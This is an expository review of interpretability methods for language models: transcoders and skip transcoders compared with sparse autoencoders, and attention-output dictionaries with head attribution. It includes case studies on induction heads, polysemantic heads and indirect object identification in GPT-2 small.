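Neither kind of dictionary describes how an MLP turns its input into its output. In the legal example, the layer-9 MLP-output dictionary has a latent for "a legal word comes next", but its encoder computes that latent from the MLP's output. To find out what in the input activated the latent, a researcher has to trace back through the MLP, which is difficult because a latent's direction typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

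One can use gradients to estimate an earlier latent's effect on a later one, but only for the text on which they are computed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates some latent after the MLP. A gradient for one text can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames fail to activate it in other texts.

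Their alternative is the *transcoder*, an idea that others had proposed but not explored in detail. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A latent's encoder row $e_i$ now shows what it responds to in the MLP's input, and its decoder direction $d_i$ shows what it adds to the stream. This makes it possible to connect layers directly. Leaving aside the rescaling before each MLP, latent $i$ in an earlier transcoder contributes

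$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of latent $j$ in a later one at the same token. The first factor changes with the text. The second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every text. If the layer-5 latent for legal language has an activity of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the layer-9 latent. At an activity of 1 it contributes 0.5. Ge and colleagues, who use transcoders for the MLPs in their circuits, call this property edge invariance.

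Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to infer what a latent in GPT-2 small responded to without reading any of the text that activated it. For one layer-8 latent, they found contributions from earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, opening brackets and years such as 1973. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most included such citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

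The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to the surname. Some researchers still use single-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set of them for Qwen-3, each with 163,840 latents. Others now prefer cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers.

### Do transcoders learn better latents than SAEs?

Transcoders make tracing easier, and their latents seem about as interpretable as those of SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random transcoder latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's inputs, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable, a difference well within chance.

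In that study, 16 of the SAE's 38 interpretable latents seemed to respond to one particular token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's 41. The MLP's input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so this roughly compares what the stream contains with what one MLP does with it. The stream still carries the identity of the current token at layer 15, so the MLP there would add little by writing it again. The numbers are small, but they fit the additive account.

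Paulo and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Pythia, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, this time against SAEs on the MLP's *outputs*. They also introduced the *skip transcoder*, which adds a linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The path can handle whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is linear, leaving the latents for the rest.

To measure interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B explain each latent, then scored the explanations with two tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and judges whether a passage activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. About half the test passages activate the latent, so guessing would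 score roughly 50% on detection. The table gives the results for SAEs and skip transcoders, along with the percentage increase in the model's loss when each replaces the MLP's output.

| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing, SAE / skip | Detection, SAE / skip | Rise in loss, SAE / skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% / 86.4% | 70.2% / 80.9% | 1.10% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% / 86.9% | 67.2% / 81.1% | 0.79% / 0.59% |
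| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% / 89.5% | 72.7% / 83.8% | 0.49% / 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% / 85.7% | 71.7% / 79.4% | 1.50% / 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% / 84.6% | 75.8% / 79.6% | 1.60% / 0.53% |

The skip transcoder does better in every row. Paulo and colleagues report scores for plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M. With 32 active latents, these were nearly as interpretable as the skip version, scoring 85.4% on fuzzing, but they raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. With 64 active latents, they raised it by 1.46%. More active latents should reduce the error, so training noise may have affected the figures. At least in this model, the gain in interpretability came mostly from predicting the output from the input, and the lower loss came from the skip connection.

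That conflicts with Dunefsky and colleagues, who found that plain transcoders matched or beat MLP-output SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and loss in three models. They warn that they tuned the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for the SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that published comparisons of this trade-off disagree on the ranking. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found transcoders comparable to SAEs or modestly better in all six configurations tested. Other designs may do better than either. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes a sparse substitute for the MLP, called a Mixture of Decoders, which preserved the loss of four language models notably better than transcoders did.

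Some of the interpretability gap in the table may also come from the encoders taking different vectors as input, rather than from transcoding. The scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The SAE's encoder takes the MLP's output, while the transcoder's takes the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues found almost no gap when they gave both encoders the same input, though they used only 50 latents from each. Scoring an SAE trained on the MLP's input in the same automated way would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of vector.

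Based on their results, Paulo and colleagues advise researchers to move from MLP-output SAEs to skip transcoders. They also suggest that anyone who plans to train several dictionaries on one model should consider transcoders in place of residual-stream SAEs. The table doesn't directly support that second suggestion, because it includes no residual-stream SAEs. The suggestion rests mainly on the similarity between dictionaries for nearby layers. Paulo and colleagues also propose adding the identity matrix to $W_{skip}$, so that the transcoder predicts the whole stream after the MLP. But everything the earlier layers wrote would then pass through the skip path without any latents to describe it, so someone who wants to know what is in the stream would still need an SAE there.

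### Transcoder latents and MLP neurons

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether a transcoder has found them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoid this problem in *Sparse Transformer* by building a model with known units. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, most of them easy to interpret, and only eight can be active at a time. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, which is the structure an SAE assumes.

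They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these MLPs, each with 8,192 latents and eight active, and found the latent closest to each neuron's output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.01 against 0.038, even though the SAE's input was the same vector it had to reconstruct. So an SAE can reconstruct an MLP's output quite accurately using directions that differ considerably from the MLP's own.

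A transcoder has almost the same form as this MLP, so the gap could come from the transcoder copying it. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with four active latents, which makes an exact copy impossible, and the gap remained, at 0.661 against 0.378. It also remained under other sparsity rules. But the model is very small, and the test counts only neurons as true features. Neurons in an ordinary MLP respond to many unrelated things, so it is less clear that finding them would be a success.

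Transcoders for ordinary models do seem to find many individual MLP neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found a distinct group of latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these "neuron features" make up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, but they account for 57.9% to 82.8% of all latent activity. They are rare in early layers.

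There is less evidence that the remaining latents describe the MLP's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, and found that the agreement comes mainly from the neuron features. The other latents also vary more between training runs, though this depends on the transcoder's width. With 32,000 latents, about 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred in another run were neuron features. With a million latents, only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring latents were, so more than half matched no single neuron.

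They also tried keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, instead of using a transcoder, and correcting the result with a learned linear map. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. A neuron's strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of a transcoder latent, but its weaker activations were less so.

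Transcoders kept a clear advantage over neurons in detecting specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The latent was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

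## How is a dictionary trained on the joined outputs of attention heads?

An attention layer is easier to trace through than an MLP because, given the attention weights for a text, the rest of each head's computation is linear. Each head's output is therefore an exact sum of one part per token. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) built their method on this property in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They train one sparse autoencoder per attention layer, then work out which heads and tokens activated a given latent.

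### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

Head $j$ derives a value vector $v_{j,s}$ from the residual stream at each token $s$. Its output at token $t$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by its attention $A_{j,t,s}$:

$$z_{j,t} = \sum_{s \le t} A_{j,t,s}\, v_{j,s}$$

Kissane and colleagues did most of their work on GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads in each layer. Each $z_j$ has 64 numbers, so the joined vector $z_{cat}$ has 768.

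Kissane and colleagues trained their dictionaries much as Bricken and colleagues did, with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Most of the GPT-2 small dictionaries have 24,576 latents, and each took a night to train on a single GPU. Kissane and colleagues aimed for about 20 active latents and 80% of the loss recovered, roughly what Bricken and colleagues had achieved. They think limited computing power probably left them far from the best trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered.

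*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), their earlier write-up, describes a first attempt on a two-layer model. To prevent dead latents, they stopped four times during training to give new random weights to latents that had recently been active on fewer than about one token in ten million. Even so, 24% of the latents ended up dead.

Kissane and colleagues trained a single dictionary rather than a small one for each head because several heads may write one feature together. Suppose a feature with an activity of 5 appears as a vector of length 4 in one head's output and a vector of length 3 in another's. Separate dictionaries would each need a latent for it, and nothing would show that the two latents represent the same feature. In the joined output, the two parts form one vector of length $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$, which a single latent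 can represent.

The drawback is that a joint dictionary may merge two features into one latent if they usually occur together, even when different heads write them. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* gives a possible example, a latent for questions beginning with "Which" that draws on several heads. In a text with two such questions, one head attended mostly to the more recent "Which" and another to both about equally. Kissane and colleagues could not tell whether the heads were writing one feature together or the latent was adding up several similar ones.

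### Head shares from the decoder weights

Because each head has its own stretch of $z_{cat}$, each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ also divides into one slice per head, $d_{i,1}, \dots, d_{i,n}$. Kissane and colleagues use the length of a slice to estimate how strongly that head writes the latent. They call this *weight-based head attribution*. The share of head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

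If a layer has three heads and a latent's slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the lengths add up to 1.4, so the shares are $0.8/1.4 \approx 57\%$, $0.6/1.4 \approx 43\%$ and 0%. The calculation needs only the dictionary's weights and no text, so it takes little compute to sort all of a layer's latents by their share for one head and read the top ten.

There is some evidence that a latent with a large share for one head reflects what that head does. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues selected 586 latents with a share of at least 60% for one *induction head*, a head that continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Of these, 450 passed a test of whether they were active where a particular token would continue a repeated sequence. Only 3 of 500 latents with a share below 10% passed.

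However, the score uses lengths measured before $W_O$, which are partly arbitrary. If someone doubled the second head's value vectors and halved the part of $W_O$ that multiplies them, the model's outputs would stay the same. But the second slice would be twice as long relative to the first, and the shares would change from 57% and 43% to 40% and 60%. Measuring each slice after multiplying it by its own block of $W_O$, as $\lVert W_O^{(j)} d_{i,j} \rVert$, would avoid this problem.

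The decoder direction also roughly shows how a latent affects the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues multiply it by $W_O$ to get the vector that the latent adds to the residual stream, then by the model's final matrix $W_U$, which turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. For a latent that is active in text about pets, words such as "dog" and "canine" score highest. These scores leave out any effect the latent has through later layers.

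### Direct feature attribution

The decoder shares are the same for every text. To find out what activated a latent in one particular text, Kissane and colleagues use its encoder row $w_i$, which they also cut into slices. Leaving out the biases, the latent's value before the ReLU is

$$f_i^{pre} = w_i \cdot z_{cat} = \sum_j w_{i,j} \cdot z_j$$

Each term in the sum is one head's contribution. Substituting the formula for $z_j$ divides it further, by source token:

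$$f_{i,t}^{pre} = \sum_j \sum_{s \le t} A_{j,t,s}\,(w_{i,j} \cdot v_{j,s})$$

They call this *direct feature attribution* and report it by head or by source token, depending on which sum they do first. Here is an invented example with two heads and a latent that detects text about pets. The latent is active at "slept" in the text "The dog slept". Each entry is an attention weight multiplied by $w_{i,j} \cdot v_{j,s}$.

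| | "The" | "dog" | "slept" | By head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| By source token | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Head 1 supplies 86% of the total and the word "dog" supplies 88%. With an encoder bias of −0.3, the latent's activity is 4.0.

A reader of *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* objected that the activity can't be divided among heads in this way because ReLU is not linear. Kissane and colleagues replied that they divide the value before the ReLU, which equals the final activity whenever the latent is active. The contributions therefore add up to the activity of an active latent, but removing one may not lower the activity by the same amount. If the dictionary used JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, removing the 3.8 from "dog" would leave 0.2,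 which is below the threshold, so the latent would switch off and its activity would fall by 4 instead of 3.8.

A more serious restriction is that the attention weights have to stay fixed. They also depend on the text, through a separate comparison between tokens that ends in a softmax, which makes the weights sum to one. Suppose the text were "The baby slept", and "baby" contributed nothing to the pet latent. Going by the table, head 1 would still contribute 0.2, from "slept". But head 1 might attend less to "baby" than to "dog", with new weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Its contribution would then be $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, three times the predicted value, even if the value vector at "slept" did not change. Direct feature attribution therefore divides up exactly what the heads moved, but it does not explain why they attended to those tokens.

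To summarise how much each head contributes to a latent over a large body of text, Kissane and colleagues square each head's contributions, add them up, and divide by the total for all heads. Squaring increases the leading head's share. In the table, head 1's share would be $3.7^2/(3.7^2+0.6^2) \approx 97\%$, compared with 86% of the plain sum. When they report that one head accounts for 94% of a latent by this measure, its share of the plain sum may be noticeably smaller.

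The encoder and decoder can also point to different heads for the same latent. For the "Which" latent, direct feature attribution, which uses the encoder, identified a head that the decoder weights did not, and Kissane and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. One possible reason is that the encoder can detect a feature from anything that tends to accompany it, whereas the decoder has to reconstruct the vector.

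### Tracing a latent back through several layers

A value vector is itself a linear function of the residual stream at its source token, provided that the rescaling before the attention layer (LayerNorm in GPT-2) is also held fixed. The residual stream, in turn, is a sum of what earlier components wrote. Kissane and colleagues use this to repeat the attribution layer after layer, which they call *recursive direct feature attribution*. It also requires dictionaries for the residual stream, and they use an existing set for GPT-2 small. The steps are:

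1. Choose an attention latent that is active at some token.
2. Divide its activity among the source tokens, and choose one of them.
3. Divide that token's contribution among the residual-stream latents active there, plus a term for whatever the residual-stream dictionary failed to reconstruct.
4. Choose one of those latents and divide its activity among the earlier components: the token and position embeddings, every attention output and every MLP output.
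5. Divide an earlier attention output among the latents of its own dictionary.
6. Choose one of these and start again from step 1, with the source token as the new starting point.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also starts with dictionaries for the inputs and output of an attention layer, and writes each as a weighted sum of features.

Kissane and colleagues tried the recursive method on the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". They began with a latent in layer 10 at the last token. The largest contribution, 0.52, came from the word "is", while "Dave" contributed only 0.11. They then traced a residual-stream latent at "is" back to the attention output of layer 2, where they found a latent that detects tokens following "Dave". They concluded that the model carries information about "Dave" to the end of the text through "is".

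The latent they followed accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.52, while the reconstruction error at "is" accounts for 0.13, more than any single latent. The trace shows that the route exists, but most of what "is" contributed must have come through other latents or the error term.

The largest contributor to the traced latent was the MLP in layer 5, at 3.14, ahead of the layer-2 attention output at 2.61. The recursion stops at the MLP because its activation function prevents its output from being split into a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. For example, a ReLU neuron that receives 3 from one latent and −2 from another outputs 1. Removing the first latent lowers the output by 1, and removing the second raises it by 2. These effects don't add up to the output, and they would change if a third latent were active. Holding the attention weights fixed makes a head linear, but an MLP has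 no equivalent quantity that one can hold fixed and still predict the effect of changing an input. Transcoders allow the trace to continue through the MLP, but it then depends on how well they imitate the MLP.

### Before or after $W_O$

Kissane and colleagues expect the same features before and after $W_O$, because the attention output is only a linear transformation of the joined vector. In the earlier write-up, they call the choice between the two "basically a technicality".

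For a perfect dictionary they would be right. If $z_{cat}$ is exactly a sum of a few directions, $\sum_i f_i d_i$, then the attention output is $\sum_i f_i\,(W_O d_i)$, with the same latents active to the same degree. A real dictionary leaves an error $e = z_{cat} - \hat{z}_{cat}$, though. Its squared length is $e^\top e$ before $W_O$ and, after it,

$$\lVert W_O e \rVert^2 = e^\top W_O^\top W_O\, e$$

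The matrix $W_O^\top W_O$ therefore sets how much an error along each direction counts. The two measures agree, up to a constant factor, only if $W_O$ stretches every direction equally.

This can change which features a dictionary learns. Suppose two features, $p$ and $q$, lie along perpendicular directions and always occur together, and the dictionary can use only one latent at a time. Suppose also that $W_O$ halves vectors along $p$ and triples vectors along $q$, keeping them perpendicular. Then $W_O^\top W_O$ gives $p$ a weight of 0.25 and $q$ a weight of 9.

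| | Feature $p$ | Feature $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length in the joined vector | 4 | 2 |
| Squared error if left out, before $W_O$ | 16 | 4 |
| Length in the attention output | 2 | 6 |
| Squared error if left out, after $W_O$ | 4 | 36 |

If a dictionary can represent only one of $p$ and $q$, its error is lower with $p$ when it is trained before $W_O$, and with $q$ when it is trained after. Rescaling the activations by a constant before training, as the large suites do, doesn't change this, because both errors change in the same proportion. An L1 penalty would widen the difference because it grows with the latents' activations, which, for directions of fixed length, are 4 and 2 before $W_O$ and 2 and 6 after it. TopK and L0 rules would not have this effect, because they depend only on the number of active latents.

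How much this matters depends on how unevenly $W_O$ stretches the directions that the heads use. In the extreme case, $W_O$ maps some directions to zero, as it must whenever the joined vector has more dimensions than the residual stream. A dictionary trained before $W_O$ may then use latents to represent activity that never reaches the rest of the model.

Kissane and colleagues don't test their expectation, but they note that Ge and colleagues, who trained on GPT-2's attention outputs after $W_O$, found some of the same kinds of latents, including induction ones. This suggests that at least some prominent families appear both before and after $W_O$, but it is little evidence about rarer features. A proper test would train dictionaries before and after $W_O$ in one layer, with equal width and L0, multiply the decoder directions of the "before" dictionary by $W_O$, and count how many match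 directions in the other. It would also need to compare pairs of dictionaries trained on the same side, as a baseline.

Training after $W_O$ gives up less than it might seem. The attention output is still a sum over heads, apart from any constant bias, so for a dictionary trained there with encoder row $u_i$,

$$u_i \cdot a = \sum_j u_i \cdot \left(W_O^{(j)} z_j\right)$$

and one can calculate each head's contribution as before, and each source token's as well. The decoder shares are what is lost, because all the heads write into the same coordinates and the decoder direction no longer has separate slices. It would also be possible to train on the joined vector but measure the error after $W_O$. That would keep the slices while giving each direction the weight it has in the residual stream.

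Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's attention autoencoders on activations from before $W_O$, so anyone can calculate head shares from the published weights. He, Shu and colleagues trained Llama Scope's on activations from after $W_O$, so head attribution there requires running the model. Gemma 2 rescales the attention output after $W_O$ by a factor that varies from token to token, so an error of a given length in the joined vector matters less where the attention output is large.

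## What have attention-output dictionaries shown about attention heads?

Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary for every attention layer of GPT-2 small, one for the second layer of a two-layer model, and one for layer 6 of Google's Gemma 2B. Two of them then tried to interpret 30 random live latents from each dictionary. They accepted an explanation only if there was a clear pattern, such as one that fitted all 20 of the passages that activated the latent most and a sample of weaker activations. They could explain an average of 80% of the sampled latents in GPT-2 small, from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4, and 66% in Gemma 2B. These percentages are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77% and the raters were judging their own dictionaries.

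### Three families of latents

Kissane and colleagues found three kinds of latents in every model they studied. *Induction* latents predict that a token will follow the current one because it did so earlier in the text. *Local context* latents stay active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question. *High-level context* latents stay active for almost all of a passage on some subject. All three depend on information from earlier tokens, which attention supplies.

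Kissane and colleagues' example of a local context latent is active in questions that begin with "Which". It raises the score of a question mark as the next token. They compared its activity with a crude rule that marks the ten tokens after "Which", stopping early at punctuation. Strong activations nearly always fell on tokens the rule marked, but weaker ones were more mixed. Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the latent's activity. Over half of these heads' contribution came from the earlier "Which", rising to over 95% where the latent's activity was above 2.

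The high-level example is a latent for text about pets. A single head can produce most of this latent's activation by attending to earlier words such as "dog" and "veterinary" and moving information from them to the current token. At activations above 2, words from a hand-written list of pet terms explained over 90% of the variation in that head's contribution.

GPT-2 small also had families of latents that Kissane and colleagues had not seen in the two-layer model. Some detect repeated tokens, and others continue a sequence, for example by raising the score of "17" after "16". Some predict a name from earlier in the text, and others lower the score of a token that has already appeared. The researchers were surprised by a latent that predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half", because this seems to require checking two conditions at once, which they would have expected an MLP to do.

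Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar results in *Progress on Attention* (2025). Their attention-output latents were broadly interpretable and included induction and succession latents. They describe the report as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### The "board" latent

Kissane and colleagues studied one induction latent in the two-layer model in much more detail. Suppose a text contains "blackboard", which the tokenizer splits into "black" and "board". When "black" appears again, this latent activates and raises the score of "board" as the next token.

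Kissane and colleagues first tested *specificity*, meaning how reliably the latent's activity indicates this situation. They wrote a rule that flags a token if "board" followed an earlier copy of it, then compared the flags with the latent's activity. Strong activations matched the rule closely, while weak ones included many false positives. Some of these were approximate repetitions that the rule was too simple to catch. They suggest that others arise because the dictionary is too small, so that this latent helps represent features that have no latent of their own.

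The second test measured *sensitivity*, or how often the latent misses a case. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 that the rule flagged but where the latent was inactive. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction in any of them, often because the text gave a stronger reason to repeat some other token. The rule was at fault, so these cases don't count against the latent. The 68 should be compared with the total number of tokens the rule flagged, which must be far below a million because most texts never repeat a word that came before "board".

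In a repeated string of random tokens, the latent was active only where "board" was due to recur, so it was not detecting induction in general. Nor was it active whenever the model expected "board". It stayed inactive on a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board". It became active when Kissane and colleagues added an earlier mention of a chalkboard.

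They also removed the latent and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Places where "board" was the next token accounted for 82% of the resulting increase in loss. So there is strong evidence that the latent detects what they say it does, though they chose it by hand and the model has only two layers.

It is less clear that "board" induction is a separate unit of the model's computation. The 586 latents that draw mainly on the model's induction head make up about 5% of the dictionary's live latents. A full set, with one for each of the 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary, would need about three times as many latents as this dictionary has. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, gives a reason to doubt that these induction latents are separate features. A head that copies whatever it attends to can write along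 many directions, but each latent writes along only one, so a dictionary has to split the copying among many latents even if it would be better understood as one behaviour.

Jermyn and colleagues found some evidence for this view using *multi-token transcoders*. These predict an attention layer's output from the vectors at its input, and each latent has its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns. The induction latents relied mostly on known induction heads. Often several of these latents had almost identical mixtures, so they attended to the same places but moved different information.

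### How many roles does a head have?

For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues looked for a common theme among the ten latents with the largest decoder share for that head. In 14 heads (9.7%), all ten latents seemed closely related. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and in four, the latents fell into exactly two groups. The remaining 118 heads had more varied latents. Because only 14 heads were candidates for a single role, Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they perform at least two different tasks.

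They checked this without a dictionary for one head, 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10, counting both from zero). Its top latents suggested two unrelated tasks:

- copying a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" leads the model to end "Image 5/8" with an 8
- predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web address, such as a link to a picture on Twitter.

Kissane and colleagues wrote artificial prompts for each task, then removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss the most on both tasks. This is good evidence that 10.2 contributes to both, but the estimate for the other heads still depends on the latents and one annotator's judgement of them.

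Kissane and colleagues argue that ten unrelated latents are evidence that a head does several tasks, but that ten related ones can't establish that it does only one, because its most prominent task may hide the others. They therefore treat their estimate of the proportion of polysemantic heads as a lower bound. The estimate could also be too high, because it depends on how broadly one defines a task. For example, all ten latents for head 5.10 raise the scores of words that suit the text's subject. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, though Kissane and colleagues say that it could equally be called a general "context" head. Counting the eight heads with minor exceptions as having one role would by itself lower the estimate to about 85%.

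Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified as the one that picks out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. On ordinary text, it also helps classify sentiment and follow a dialogue between two speakers. Different model features are active in each case, but the head's weights map many of them close together, and in every case the head finds and copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Their best guess is that the head has a single role, though they examined only a handful of examples and have no precise description to test. An annotator who saw ten latents for such a head, some for answer letters and others for speakers' names, might well count it as polysemantic.

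Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small has one broad, well-studied role. *Copy Suppression* (2023) described how it lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. This account explains 76.9% of the head's impact and covers the whole range of the model's training text. Kissane and colleagues' layer-10 dictionary also contains suppression latents that depend mainly on 10.7, but their list of notable heads omits it. Because the head suppresses many different tokens, here too a set of latents can look more varied than the operation behind them.

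Other heads do combine tasks that are hard to bring under one description. Luger and colleagues found an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three behaviours:

- At a newline, it attends to the previous newline, which helps the model to work out the width of a line.
- Within a long word that the tokenizer has split, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one.
- In a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.

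Luger and colleagues identified these behaviours from attention patterns, without an attention-output dictionary. They then found the few directions along which the head's queries, keys and outputs each varied most, and in all three the behaviours formed separate clusters. They also varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only when the year is between 1000 and 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of the underlying features had revealed. These results confirm that polysemantic heads exist in a much larger model, but they provide little evidence of how common such heads are, because Luger and colleagues chose this one for how easily its behaviours could be separated.

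Conversely, one task may be spread over several heads, as may be the case for the "Which" latent. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by restricting each latent in a multi-token transcoder to a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents, and those latents were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate support for *attention superposition*, the hypothesis that features of attention are spread across heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of it from a real language model.

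### Two induction heads in layer 5

Language models contain many induction heads that seem to do the same job, and it was unclear why. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues looked at the top ten latents for each and noticed that those for 5.1 tended to be active only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. If "A B C" had appeared earlier in a text, a second "A B" would activate them, but a second "B" alone would not. They called this *long-prefix induction*, as opposed to *short-prefix induction*, which needs only one matching token.

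They tested this idea only on the heads themselves, without the dictionary. They generated random strings of tokens with repeated sections of different lengths and measured each head's *induction score*, its average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy of the matching text. Head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 with one matching token, but its score rose sharply to over 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token, and its score rose much less.

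They then found real examples of long-prefix induction in the training text and replaced the "A" in the second "A B" with a random token, leaving only "B" to match. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

Two further tests gave the same result. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token increased sharply as the match got longer, while 5.5's stayed fairly constant. In a random sample of training text, most cases of strong attention by 5.1 were long-prefix matches, whereas most of 5.5's were single-token matches.

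This is probably the best-supported finding about heads from these dictionaries, because the latents suggested the hypothesis and evidence from both artificial and natural text confirmed it. Using their own dictionaries, Ge and colleagues traced a GPT-2 latent that predicts "M" after a second "Web" in a sentence about WebM video, and found that most of the contributions came through head 5.1. The sentence contains "in WebM" twice, so the matching prefix is longer than one token, as expected for a long-prefix head.

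Still, a difference between two heads in one small model only partly explains why models have so many induction heads. How induction heads differ may also vary between models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier found long-prefix induction in both of the induction heads they studied in a two-layer attention-only model.

Luger and colleagues found that induction heads also differ in the kind of match they require. In Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copy after a literal match, while those in the middle layers accept looser matches. One middle-layer head matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream" and raises the score of a line break. Others match words across languages, antonyms, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The rhyming head matches more loosely than a literal induction head but copies in the same way. Together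 with the result for layer 5, this suggests that apparently redundant induction heads can differ in the length or kind of match they require.

### The signal for the repeated name

Kissane and colleagues' other main case study concerns *indirect object identification*. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small can do this, and Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads are involved. In their account:

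1. At the second "John", induction heads and heads that detect duplicates write to the residual stream that the name is a repeat. They also write a *positional signal* about the first "John".
2. At the final "to", a second group of heads collects this information and uses it to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. The later heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Wang and colleagues did not work out what the positional signal was. It might have been the absolute position of the first "John", for example, or its distance from the second.

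To find out, Kissane and colleagues used the dictionary for layer 5. They took the hundreds of latents that were active at the second "John" in at least one of their prompts, switched them off one at a time, and measured the change in the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Only three latents lowered it by more than 0.2 on average when switched off. Two mattered most when the repeated name had come before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third when it had come after, as in "Mary and John". The text that activated these latents suggested that each detects a repeated token that previously stood on a particular side of "and".

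In *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) add that all three latents draw mainly on one induction head, 5.5. The head's attention pattern would look like ordinary induction for either order of the names, so the distinction would be very hard to notice by studying the head alone.

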